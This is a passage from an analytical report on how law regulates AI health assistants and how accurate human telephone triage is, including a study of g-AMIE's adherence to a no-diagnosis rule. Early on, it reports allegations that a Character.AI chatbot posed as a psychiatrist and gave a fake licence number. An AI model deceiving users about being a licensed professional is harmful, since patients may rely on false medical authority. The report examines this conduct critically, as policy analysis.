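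States can also use much older laws. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets users create chatbot characters and has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026). The suit relies on the state's decades-old Medical Practice Act rather than an AI statute, as Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* explains. McDermott's *Character flaw* calls the suit the first enforcement action to accuse an AI chatbot of practising medicine without a licence.

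Pennsylvania's complaint against Character.AI describes a character named Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." A state investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty. According to Michigan Public (2026), the chatbot mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and replied that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the conduct immediately. The allegations were still unproven when Duane Morris wrote about them in May.

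Makers of health assistants might not learn much from a ruling against the company. Emilie's worst statements were false claims to be a doctor, which a restricted assistant can avoid by introducing itself as software. A tool that says it is software and then tells Ruth she has angina would be a harder case. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June, but McDermott describes that complaint as a consumer protection case.

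### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is class I. Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves, but an outside body must assess software in the higher classes.

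The dispute over whether judging urgency is a form of diagnosis comes up again with triage software. For chest pain, a triage tool's recommendation determines how soon a patient gets treatment, so a developer would find it hard to defend the claim that the tool informs neither diagnosis nor treatment and belongs in class I. If Rule 11 does cover triage, its wording suggests a class well above IIa, because a patient sent home with a heart attack could die.

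The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk systems includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". An AI tool is also high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, so a class IIa assistant could be high-risk even if it never handled emergencies. As adopted, the Act applied the duties to listed systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether they bind an emergency triage tool in December 2026 depends on that amendment, so a deployer needs to check the Act's current text.

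NHS Pathways is classified much lower than its importance might suggest. NHS Digital's instructions, last edited in July 2024, list it as a class I device under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Those regulations derive from an older EU directive, which reserved class IIa for diagnostic devices that allow "direct diagnosis" or monitor vital functions. Officials' insistence that Pathways does not diagnose therefore has a regulatory use as well as a clinical one. Under the instructions, only trained users working under a licence may use the system, and clinicians should not rely on its output alone. A developer who cites Pathways as a precedent for a chatbot would have to explain what replaces those safeguards.

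### What "this is not medical advice" achieves

A disclaimer carries some weight in device law because it is evidence of what the maker intends. But American regulators can also look at a product's advertising, design and distribution. The FDA's wellness policy explicitly includes the user interface and functionality alongside the labelling. If a company builds a screen headed "Your likely conditions", small print denying diagnosis will do little to change the product's intended use.

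This test is awkward to apply to language models. A general chatbot can tell Ruth that she has angina in answer to one question, even if nobody intended it to. A single reply like this is weak evidence of what the company intended. But if the company knows such replies are common and doesn't stop them, it becomes harder to call them unintended.

The EU defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. A disclaimer may therefore count for more in Europe, but advertising that contradicts it counts for more too. A company takes a risk if it promises to tell users what their symptoms mean and elsewhere denies offering a diagnosis.

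Disclaimers offer less protection under licensing law, because it covers what someone did or claimed to be. According to Dechert, Character Technologies argues that users who know a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. The argument resembles the reliance condition in Ontario's rule on communicating a diagnosis. It has some force for an obviously invented character, though a fake licence number seems designed to make users believe the character is a real professional. The argument would be very weak for Ruth's assistant, since her health service wants her to act on what it tells her.

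A New York bill, S7263A, would stop chatbot operators from disclaiming liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. It passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026, and Dechert described it as awaiting action in the Assembly. The bill is compatible with Utah's approach, which requires disclosure, and the two together seem about right. Patients should know that they are talking to software, but knowing it doesn't help them recognise bad advice.

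### An intake tool and a triage tool under the same rules

The table gives one interpretation of how the main rules would treat two versions of Ruth's assistant, neither of which names a disease. The first only collects her history and sends it to a clinician. The second also tells her how soon to get care and where.

| Rule | Collects history only | Also recommends a level of care |
|---|---|---|
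| FDA device rules | Probably exempt, if it only summarises her answers for a clinician | A device, but probably within enforcement discretion if it works like a questionnaire |
| California's limits on health plans' unlicensed staff, applied by analogy | Allowed on behalf of licensed staff | Not allowed |
| EU device rules | Class I or not a device | Probably class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk, because it only prepares for a human assessment | High-risk if it triages emergencies or needs outside assessment as a device |
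| UK device rules | Probably not a device | Class I if NHS Pathways is a fair precedent |

The intake tool can comply with every rule more easily, but it is rarely as simple in practice as on paper. If Ruth types that the pain has spread to her jaw, a tool that only collects history would move on to the next question, which would be dangerous. If it tells her to call an ambulance, it has recommended a level of care. One option is to show every user the same emergency warning before the interview starts, which involves no judgement about Ruth. But a general warning is easy to skip, and she may not realise that it applies to her.

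Another way is to connect the patient to a nurse as soon as she reports an emergency symptom, as Kaiser's call centres did under an arrangement that California accepted. The FDA's discretion list also includes apps that let a user start a preset call to a nurse or emergency services. In the United States, at least, a developer has little reason to remove red-flag questions to simplify the tool's legal classification. The greater legal risk for the triage tool comes from licensing law, particularly in states that treat assessing urgency as work for licensed people.

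### Is the law too loose or too strict?

Liu and Liu argue that oversight has not kept up with assistants that companies offer directly to consumers. Rules differ between jurisdictions, and it is often unclear whether a product counts as a medical device. The main US health privacy law generally binds only health care organisations, insurers and their contractors, so many conversations with consumer chatbots fall outside it. Liu and Liu also cite case reports of chatbots that encouraged people to stop psychiatric medicines abruptly. They propose certification that gets stricter as risk rises, along with adverse-event reporting and independent safety evaluation.

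Under the FDA's enforcement discretion, a consumer triage tool can reach millions of people without the agency ever checking how many emergencies it misses. Some health care providers worry about who will answer for mistakes. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

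The Cato Institute accepts laws that make providers disclose their use of AI, but argues that bans on AI diagnosis, therapy and treatment suggestions violate the autonomy of adults who want to consult a bot. Some patients may prefer software that doesn't judge them. Cato also expects FDA review to favour large companies that can afford it, and medical boards to protect their own professions from competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, makes a milder argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by a tool's autonomy and the harm it could cause, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

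The autonomy argument is strongest when people can judge the advice they get. It is rather weak for chest pain, where a patient may not find out that the advice was wrong until they have a heart attack. Cato's complaint about the FDA also fits consumer triage tools poorly, since the agency already leaves many of them alone. The complaint is stronger for software that helps nurses with urgent decisions, because that software can need full review even though a trained person reads the output. Current American rules are probably too loose for triage tools that patients use alone and too strict for some that professionals supervise.

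### Licensing software as a practitioner

Some proposals would treat a capable AI system more like a clinician than a product. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe medicines if the FDA had authorised the system and the state allowed it to prescribe. The bill went to a House committee, which had held no hearings on it when Cato wrote about it. Cato likes the bill's aim but dislikes both conditions.

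The FDA is considering a more limited idea, a *competency-based* review that borrows from how the health professions evaluate and credential clinicians. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying it would adapt the approach to device law. The review would happen before sale and would not license the software. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers still question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

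Comparing AI assistants with clinicians is attractive because an assistant that can discuss any symptom is hard to test as if it had one fixed function. A limited licence like a practical nurse's might suit a restricted assistant, allowing it to take histories and triage patients under standing orders and a named clinician's supervision. But a licence also lets a board discipline its holder, for example by suspending a nurse who tells a patient with angina to sleep it off. If an assistant gave the same advice, the board would have to decide whether to suspend it at one clinic or everywhere the same model is running, and whether an updated version counts as the same practitioner.

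## How accurate is structured telephone triage by people?

Anyone who licenses, certifies or buys a triage assistant has to decide how well it must perform, and the natural comparison is with the people who do triage now. Most of them follow a protocol, usually on a computer, that supplies the questions and suggests how urgent the case is. Estimates of how often their decisions are safe range from less than half to 97%. Much of that variation comes from differences in which callers the researchers counted.

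### Why the same service can look safe and unsafe

Huibers, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, pooled the research published up to March 2010. They called a decision safe if it did not underestimate the caller's urgency, so sending someone with a cold to hospital counted as safe. Triage was safe for 97% of the 4,934 ordinary callers in ten studies, and for 89% of real callers with highly urgent problems in five studies. Ten other studies used simulated patients, who telephoned and described invented emergencies. On average, triage was safe in 46% of those calls, with a range of 9% to 100% across studies.

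The highest and lowest averages can both be true of the same service. Suppose that 5 callers in 100 have an emergency and the service recognises 46% of emergencies. It misses 2.7 callers in 100 but is still safe for 97.3% of them, because it can hardly under-triage people who need no urgent care. By the same measure, a service that told all 100 callers to stay at home would be 95% safe. A safety figure for all callers is therefore a very poor guide to how safe the service is for the few who are in danger.

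This arithmetic does not explain the gap between 89% and 46%, since both figures describe urgent cases. Huibers and colleagues attribute it partly to how researchers judge the calls. Whoever writes a simulated case fixes the right answer in advance, so errors are easy to spot. Experts usually review real calls afterwards, when several decisions may look defensible and the problem may have turned out milder than it sounded. The simulated cases were also deliberately high-risk, and six of the ten studies tested emergency departments and urgent care centres. The true figure for urgent callers probably lies between the two, but the review does not establish where.

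Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had simulated patients call 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres without revealing that they were part of a study. The callers presented each of seven cases three times at every centre, for a total of 357 calls. Triage staff asked on average only 21% of the questions that experts considered obligatory, and reached the right outcome in 58% of calls. Nearly all the errors left the patient with too little care.

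Two other reviews add less about safety. A 2004 Cochrane review covered health care use and patient satisfaction, but Huibers and colleagues point out that it did not examine safety in detail. *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) covered two decades of research on telephone triage with digital support. According to a later paper by the same group, that review found limited evidence on accuracy and safety, particularly when the person answering the call has no clinical training. This gap is unfortunate because such a person is the closest human equivalent of a restricted assistant.

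### England's two-step system

England's NHS 111 has since produced the best data on this kind of role. Its health advisors, who use NHS Pathways, send about 24% of callers straight to emergency care and 8% to services such as a general practice, dentist or pharmacy, and they advise 15% to look after themselves. About half of all callers go on to an urgent care provider. A clinician there, usually a nurse, typically calls them back and triages them again with different software called Odyssey.

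Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, compared the health advisors' and nurses' decisions in 98,946 calls made between April 2019 and October 2020. The nurses lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in the rest. Of the 36,424 callers whom health advisors had marked as needing care within an hour, nurses decided that 17% needed only self-care or had no urgent need. They also decided that 9% of the callers marked for care within 24 hours needed it within two hours. Chest pain was the symptom most likely to lead to an upgrade, with odds 2.7 times those for abdominal pain. Callers like Ruth were therefore among those whose urgency health advisors were most likely to underestimate, in the nurses' opinion.

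These changes show that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, linked the same calls to hospital records for the following 24 hours. In that time, 18,769 patients went to an emergency department, of whom 12,814 returned home and 5,955 were admitted. The other 80,177 did not attend. The table shows each group's accuracy, calculated from the published counts, with a code of two hours or less counted as urgent.

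| | Health advisors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Callers marked urgent | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Marked urgent and attended | 14,616 | 9,188 |
| Not marked urgent and did not attend | 24,365 | 69,381 |
| Sensitivity | 14,616 of 18,769, or 77.9% | 9,188 of 18,769, or 49.0% |
| Specificity | 24,365 of 80,177, or 30.4% | 69,381 of 80,177, or 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The health advisors had higher sensitivity than the nurses largely because they marked far more callers urgent. They marked 71% of callers urgent and caught 78% of the attenders, while picking 71% of callers at random would have caught about 71%. The nurses marked only 20% of callers urgent and caught 49% of the attenders, so they were much better at telling attenders from other callers. If a code of six hours or less counts as urgent, sensitivity rises to 93.5% for health advisors and 80.4% for nurses.

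The health advisors' caution helped some very sick people. On arrival, emergency department staff judged that 3,003 patients needed immediate resuscitation or very urgent care. Nurses had given 493 of them (16%) a code less urgent than care within six hours, while the health advisors had done so for 159 (5%). Nurses had also given a code that low to 19% of the patients whom a hospital admitted within a day, although most of those went home within a day of admission and a few had come for planned treatment. Only 1.7% of all calls met either of Sexton and colleagues' definitions of potential under-triage. As in the older reviews, errors were rare across all callers but fairly common among the seriously ill.

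Attendance is an imperfect measure of need. Among attenders whose urgency was recorded, emergency departments judged about 38% to be standard or non-urgent cases. The comparison may also overstate the nurses' accuracy. They spoke to the patient last, and patients are more likely to go to hospital if a nurse tells them to, which makes the nurse's decision look correct. Part of the study period fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials urged people to reduce demand on the NHS. The software company OneAdvanced helped to fund the research and supplied data, but Sexton and colleagues say it had no role in the analysis.

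The largest limitation is that the data include only calls that had already reached a provider of urgent clinical care. They leave out the callers whom NHS 111 sent straight to an ambulance or emergency department, and nearly all those whom it told to look after themselves. The 77.9% is therefore not the sensitivity of NHS 111 as a whole, which would also include the more obvious emergencies. About 1,000 callers in the data had a self-care code, and nurses upgraded 63% of them, but these callers had reached a nurse despite the code, so they were hardly typical.

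### Callers whom triage staff tell to stay at home

The riskiest decision for a restricted assistant is to tell a patient that no clinician needs to see them, because nobody may check it. Sexton and colleagues summarise an analysis of adult NHS 111 calls from 2013 to 2017, in which 11% of callers advised to care for themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of those who went, staff assessed 88% as having urgent needs, and the hospital admitted 37%. So for every 1,000 callers told to care for themselves, about 97 had an urgent need when they reached the department and about 41 were admitted.

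Some of these 41 were not triage errors, since an illness can get worse overnight or a patient can attend with an unrelated problem. But a service that audited only its own call records might miss all of them. The same analysis found that fewer than 70% of callers whom NHS 111 referred to an ambulance or advised to attend an emergency department went to one. Many patients evidently treat triage advice as an opinion, which sometimes protects them when the advice is wrong but also means they sometimes don't benefit when it is right.

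In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues linked health and death records for 40,261 adults who had contacted NHS 111 in Yorkshire in the first months of the pandemic, at every level of urgency. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them had died or needed organ support. Triage had recommended self-care or a non-urgent assessment for 310 of these 1,200, so its sensitivity was 74.2%. Its specificity was 61.5%. This is a somewhat harsh measure of the call handlers' accuracy, because COVID-19 can start mildly and worsen within 30 days, and some of the 310 may have needed nothing more on the day they called. Still, 1.3% of the low-urgency group died or needed organ support, compared with 3% of all callers.

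### When nurses overrule the software

Health advisors in England have little freedom to depart from the protocol, whereas Dutch triage nurses can overrule their software. Dutch researchers measured how this freedom affected the triage of patients with chest discomfort. They traced the eventual diagnoses of 2,023 patients who had telephoned nine out-of-hours services between 2014 and 2016, and listened to recordings of their calls. About 14% of the patients had a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition, such as a clot in the lung.

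The software alone gave 27% of these serious cases too low an urgency, meaning a code that did not require someone to see the patient within an hour. Nurses overruled it in 13% of all calls, mostly to raise the urgency. Their changes raised sensitivity from 73% to 86% but lowered specificity from 43% to 34%. The final code was too low in 41 serious cases (14%), including any that a nurse had lowered. Of these, 36 were only one level below the threshold, and two had the lowest code, self-care advice by telephone.

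The nurses made triage safer mainly by being more cautious. Based on the published percentages, their changes added about 180 patients to the urgent group, of whom about 35, or roughly one in five, were seriously ill. Among the patients the software had marked urgent by itself, about one in six was seriously ill. The nurses were therefore only slightly better than the software at picking out seriously ill patients, but they caught some whom the software would have left waiting. Marking more patients as urgent seems worthwhile for a condition that can kill within hours.

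Overruling does not always have this effect. In another Dutch study of the same software, sensitivity was 56% before staff changed the software's urgency ratings and 54% after, while specificity rose from 61% to 65%. The change in sensitivity is well within the margin of error. A designer who adds a human reviewer to an assistant should therefore not assume the reviewer will catch the dangerous cases.

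The study of 2,023 patients included about 285 serious cases, so it is probably a better guide to chest pain than the much smaller study by Manten and colleagues, which found a sensitivity of 97% for the Dutch protocol. The two studies defined a serious case slightly differently.

### Operators in Belgium, nurses and doctors in Denmark

In *How accurate is telephone triage in out-of-hours care?*, Morreel, Colliers and colleagues (2022) tested a new Belgian protocol, known as 1733 after its telephone number, before the country relied on it. In this non-randomised simulation, they asked patients who had walked into three emergency departments and two general practice centres to call a triage line while they waited. The operators, who were not medical professionals, chose an urgency and a service for each patient. Nobody told the patients the result. The doctor who then treated each patient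 recorded where that person should have gone.

According to the published abstract, the operators advised the correct level of care for 71% of patients, too low a level for 12% and too high a level for 17%. The counts in Morreel (2022), *Ill during the weekend*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, put these figures at 69%, 19% and 12% for the 1,029 patients with complete results. The counts are more trustworthy than the abstract because anyone can add them up and check them against the study's definition of under-triage. They show that the operators chose a lower level of care than the doctor more often than a higher one, the opposite of what the abstract suggests. Doctors thought that 368 patients belonged in an emergency department, and the operators would have sent 194 of them, more than half, to a general practitioner.

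Not all of those 194 would have been in danger. Morreel points out that either service can treat many serious problems, including pneumonia and asthma attacks. Doctors may also have favoured the kind of service they worked in. The operators had received only brief training, and the Belgian authorities later had the protocol revised.

In Denmark, general practitioners answer one region's out-of-hours line, while nurses and doctors from various specialties answer another's, so the professions can be compared. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, had a panel of 24 physicians score 1,294 randomly selected call recordings. The general practitioners had no decision software, the nurses had to use it, and the other doctors could choose whether to use it.

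| | General practitioners | Nurses | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant under-triage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Clinically relevant over-triage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 35.9% | 27.7% | 43.8% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

The nurses under-triaged about half as often as the general practitioners, over-triaged about twice as often and took 60% longer. The panel nevertheless gave the general practitioners higher marks for overall quality and efficiency. The panel had no nurses, and Graversen and colleagues noticed that assessors tended to favour calls by their own kind of doctor. Adjusting for this generally made the results more favourable to the nurses.

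The software may not explain the whole difference, because the nurses' training, auditing and pay could also have improved their questioning. The nurses had taken a six-week introductory course, and their employer regularly audited their calls. They earned an hourly wage, whereas the general practitioners received a fee for each service, which gives them a reason to keep calls short. Graversen and colleagues also cite two large randomised trials in which nurse triage caused no more deaths or hospital admissions than triage by general practitioners. Those results are reassuring about nurses, but they don't show how much the software contributed.

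### The same software, different clinicians

In the English data, the protocol did not settle the decision, and who answered the telephone mattered more than anything else. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues compared how likely different clinicians using Odyssey were to choose an urgent outcome, defined as care within six hours. After adjusting for the patient's age, sex, deprivation and main symptom, as well as the service and the time of the call, they found that the odds were 55 times higher for clinicians near the top of the range than for those near the bottom. If a typical clinician marked half of all callers urgent, then for the same mix of callers, a clinician near the bottom would mark about 12% urgent and one near the top about 88%.

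Without any adjustment, the middle half of clinicians marked between 38% and 70% of their callers urgent. The variation extended to potentially harmful cases. In the follow-up with hospital records, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues looked at patients whom nurses had given a low urgency but whom a hospital admitted within a day. The odds of this outcome differed by a factor of 16 across clinicians, and one service had 5.6 times the odds of another. They were also about 1.7 times as high in calls under five minutes as in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. Odyssey's recommendation depends on how many of its questions the clinician completes, so a nurse in a hurry may be getting a recommendation based on an incomplete interview, though the clinician chooses the final urgency in any case.

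In a small Belgian experiment in Morreel's thesis, general practitioners played the same ten patients to each of 12 operators, who used the 1733 protocol. Because the cases were the same, unrecorded differences in how sick the callers were cannot explain the variation between operators. The best operator chose the right urgency in seven cases and the worst in one. One operator never underestimated the urgency, while two did so in five cases each. Overall, the operators were right 35% of the time. Two of the ten cases were potentially life-threatening, and the operators recognised them in only 10 of 24 attempts. Still, the operators rated their confidence in the urgency at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

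Those operators had trained for half a day on a protocol that Morreel considered ambiguously written, so the results are a poor guide to an established service. Nurses using another Belgian protocol, SALOMON, did far better, choosing the right level in 93% of written scenarios just after training and in 98.5% after three to six months of use. But when researchers reviewed real SALOMON calls, they judged 85.5% of the nurses' decisions appropriate, according to Morreel. The studies used different methods, and frightened callers often don't give the relevant facts as clearly as a written scenario does.

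A single accuracy figure for "nurses" or "call handlers" is therefore an average over people who make very different decisions. An assistant that matches this average could still be much worse than the best nurses on the same line, or much better than the worst.

### What a protocol buys and what it costs

The main benefit of a protocol is that it lets people without clinical training do the first assessment, as they do for more than 50,000 calls a day in England. It also prompts the person taking the call to ask questions they would otherwise skip. In the Dutch simulated calls, people asked a low share of the obligatory questions, and the Danish nurses, whose software was compulsory, left out less than the doctors did.

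It is harder to say whether a protocol makes decisions more accurate, because none of these studies gave the same people the same calls with and without one. *Call-duration and triage decisions in out of hours cooperatives with and without the use of an expert system* reports that Dutch general practitioners who were considering such systems had limited enthusiasm for them because there was no hard evidence that triage improved. They also worried about long calls. At one Belgian practice centre, secretaries without triage training chose the same urgency as a general practitioner in 77% of calls, a higher share than the 1733 operators managed with a protocol. The two studies defined a correct answer differently, so this does not prove that the protocol made decisions less accurate. But the secretaries often set the urgency too low for chest pain and shortness of breath, complaints for which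 a list of compulsory questions ought to help.

The most obvious problem is over-triage. Of every 1,000 callers in the English data, health advisors marked 712 as needing care within two hours, and 148 of those went to an emergency department. Nurses marked 202, of whom 93 went. The nurses' second assessment therefore cut the number of urgent codes by 510 per 1,000 callers, but it also meant that 55 fewer of the people who went to an emergency department had an urgent code. Without it, urgent care centres would have had to see most of those 510 people quickly, and patients with real emergencies could have waited longer. Sexton and colleagues conclude that the health advisors' triage "cannot be recommended for practice as a stand-alone service".

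Following a protocol also takes time, and reaching a decision in England requires two conversations. About 47% of Dutch patients who receive only telephone advice still have a follow-up contact, according to *Development and testing of the KERNset*, a paper on a tool for scoring triage calls. Some of these contacts are a useful safety net because they give the service a second chance to notice an emergency.

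An organisation that replaces health advisors with an assistant will probably save some of this time, but it should be wary of removing the nurses too. An assistant that performed as well as the health advisors would send most callers to urgent care, and someone would still have to work out which of them needed it.

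## How often do AI tools stay non-diagnostic when told to?

A restricted assistant has to withhold its opinion as well as triage accurately. Vedadi and colleagues published the most direct test of this restraint in July 2025. They built g-AMIE, an AI system, to interview patients without giving individualized medical advice, then had physicians check its consultations for breaches. The physicians found none in 54 of 60 consultations (90%).

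### How g-AMIE interviews a patient

g-AMIE divides the work among three agents, which all run on Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash but have different instructions. One talks to the patient, another checks each reply, and the last writes up the case for a physician. The conversation has three phases:

- *Intake.* The dialogue agent takes the patient's history. Before each reply it updates a summary of what it has learned and uses this to choose the next question. It moves on when it knows enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
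- *Validation.* The agent now keeps a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient never sees, and asks questions that would help to tell them apart. If Ruth's list contained angina and a strained muscle, it might ask whether her chest hurts when she presses on it.
- *Conclusion.* The agent summarises the history, asks the patient to correct it, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

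The conclusion of the conversation is probably the hardest phase for an assistant that must not diagnose, because the assistant invites questions just after settling on an answer. The version of AMIE that Brodeur and colleagues tried on clinic patients shared its possible diagnoses at about this point, with disclaimers, whereas g-AMIE has to decline to share any.

Vedadi and colleagues told the dialogue agent not to give advice, but they considered this instruction insufficient. A model tuned to be helpful may give a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. They added a reply checker, which screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. The checker is limited to three attempts per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long. Its instructions contain the study's definition of individualized advice and 11 sample replies, six acceptable and five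 unacceptable.

After the interview, the last agent writes a full SOAP note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees both beside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

One published transcript shows both the restriction working and a risk that comes with it. An actor played Amy, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain. Amy mentioned, without being asked, that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which suggests bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE told her this could be a sign of something significant, recorded it and moved on to her other questions, but did not tell her when to go to hospital. Shortly afterwards, she asked whether her pain could be something serious like cancer. g-AMIE acknowledged her worry and said it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. The reviewing physician later added advice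 to the message about when to go to hospital.

g-AMIE was correct by its own definition not to send Amy to a hospital, because a referral counts as advice. The design may be acceptable if a physician reads the case within minutes, but it would be dangerous for a patient like Ruth on a Sunday evening if nobody opened the note until Monday. An assistant that triages needs an explicit exception for emergencies, although every exception makes the rule harder to check.

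### A randomised study with 60 invented patients

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of American clinicians. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who can diagnose and treat patients but often work with a physician's oversight. g-AMIE and both groups communicated by text chat and had instructions not to give individualized advice.

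Actors played 60 patients, repeating each scenario for g-AMIE and for both groups of clinicians. The researchers told the actors not to expect a diagnosis, but scripted them to raise concerns and ask questions, including about what was wrong. Half the scenarios involved conditions that physician associates are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Independent physicians then rated the consultations without knowing who had conducted them.

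| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualized advice | 54 of 60 (90.0%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 43 of 60 (71.7%) |
| Consultations that "definitely" contained advice | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Other breaches | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Share of red-flag items covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |

The counts were calculated from the published percentages, and "other breaches" are those left after subtracting the definite ones. When g-AMIE, the nurse practitioners or the physician assistants gave advice in a consultation, they usually did so only once, while some physicians did so up to four times.

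g-AMIE covered more warning signs than either group of clinicians, so it did not avoid breaches merely by asking a few bland questions and ending the conversation. Each scenario had a list of ten warning signs, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. A score of 64.2% is therefore not a failure, but omissions can still matter, as Amy's vomit shows. In her scenario, the nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit and learned about both the vomit and some black stools.

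### Why the physicians breached most

Physicians were the most highly trained group but the worst at following the simple rule not to diagnose, which asked them to suppress something they do all day. Medical schools often teach students to link each question to a possible diagnosis, and physicians in independent practice tell patients what they think as soon as they are reasonably sure. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that nursing education puts more weight on the patient's history and experience, which better suits an interview without a diagnosis. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants may also be more used to leaving a decision to someone else.

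At the end of a consultation about epilepsy medicine in pregnancy, one physician told the patient to get a blood test because it was important to adjust the dose. This is fairly ordinary advice from a doctor, and it was a breach only because the overseeing physician had not yet approved the plan. Nobody had trained the clinicians for this workflow, and Stutz and Harris warn that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

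g-AMIE's interviewing style is closer to the physicians' than to the nurses', since it also forms hypotheses and asks questions to test them. Thinking about diagnoses therefore doesn't by itself make a breach inevitable. But g-AMIE also had a checker that read every message and could rewrite it, and the clinicians had no such help. A fairer comparison would give each physician a colleague who screened messages before they went out. The study had no group in which g-AMIE worked without its checker either, so it can't show how much of the 90% came from the checker and how much from the dialogue agent's own instructions.

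### What six breaches in 60 consultations can tell a buyer

g-AMIE broke the rule in six of 60 consultations. That is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is wide, from about 5% to 20% (Wilson method). The interval is about 4% to 18% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 19% to 41% for the physicians. g-AMIE was therefore very likely better than these physicians at following the rule, but its difference of one consultation from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants could easily be due to chance.

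Most organisations would want a breach rate well below 10%. Suppose a health service requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 consultation in 100 contains a breach. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no breaches in *n* consultations would be 0.99ⁿ. The service would need 299 consultations in a row without a breach to bring this chance below 5%. If it found one breach, it would need 473 consultations in total to support the same conclusion.

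The same calculation applies to the claim that none of g-AMIE's 60 consultations definitely contained advice. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9%, or nearly one consultation in 20.

These intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the 60 scenarios and real patients. There is some reason to think real patients would push harder for a diagnosis. In a field experiment described in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), two-thirds of patients' messages to a medical chatbot described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. Those patients had more reason to ask, because the chatbot had no rule against recommending treatments. But few of them had agreed beforehand to do without an answer, whereas g-AMIE's actors effectively had.

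A buyer also needs to know whether a compliance rate is a percentage of replies or of consultations. An earlier set of 100 AMIE conversations averaged about 13 turns. If a consultation has 13 replies and each has an independent 0.8% chance of containing advice, about 10% of consultations will contain a breach. A vendor could then truthfully advertise that 99.2% of replies complied, even though about one patient in ten received advice the assistant should not have given. Breaches probably cluster around direct questions, so they aren't independent, but the gap between the two rates will usually still be large.

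### Whether two people would count the same breaches

Only one rater judged each of the 60 consultations for compliance, which is a weakness because people disagree about what counts as individualized advice. During development, Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from the earlier AMIE conversations, and the students agreed 80% of the time. A second rater could easily have counted a different number of breaches by g-AMIE, such as three or ten.

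Some cases were borderline. After a patient reported a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE said a more detailed log would be helpful but the reading was fine for now. Read literally, the definition covers this, since the reply recommends monitoring and reassures a specific patient about a specific result, but the rater did not consider it definite advice. Another patient said a pathology report had found a "complete mole" after her miscarriage and that she did not know what this meant. The nurse practitioner explained what a molar pregnancy is, said it can be associated with cancer, and added that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level. Most people would call the explanation information, because the diagnosis came from the report, but the remark about monitoring is harder to defend as information.

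The students' scale had a related problem. The students could rate a turn "definitely" advice only if it named a diagnosis, test or treatment, and "probably" advice if it named none. Of the eight replies to Ruth discussed earlier, "This is not your heart" would get the lower rating, although it is one of the most dangerous. If the study's raters used the same standard, zero definite breaches would mean that g-AMIE avoided naming diagnoses, tests and treatments, but it could still have given advice.

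Other evaluations set different limits. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) asks an assistant to avoid "definitive" diagnoses and lets it discuss a patient's medicines in phrases such as "your provider may recommend". g-AMIE's rule would forbid many of these phrases, so the same response could pass one test and fail the other.

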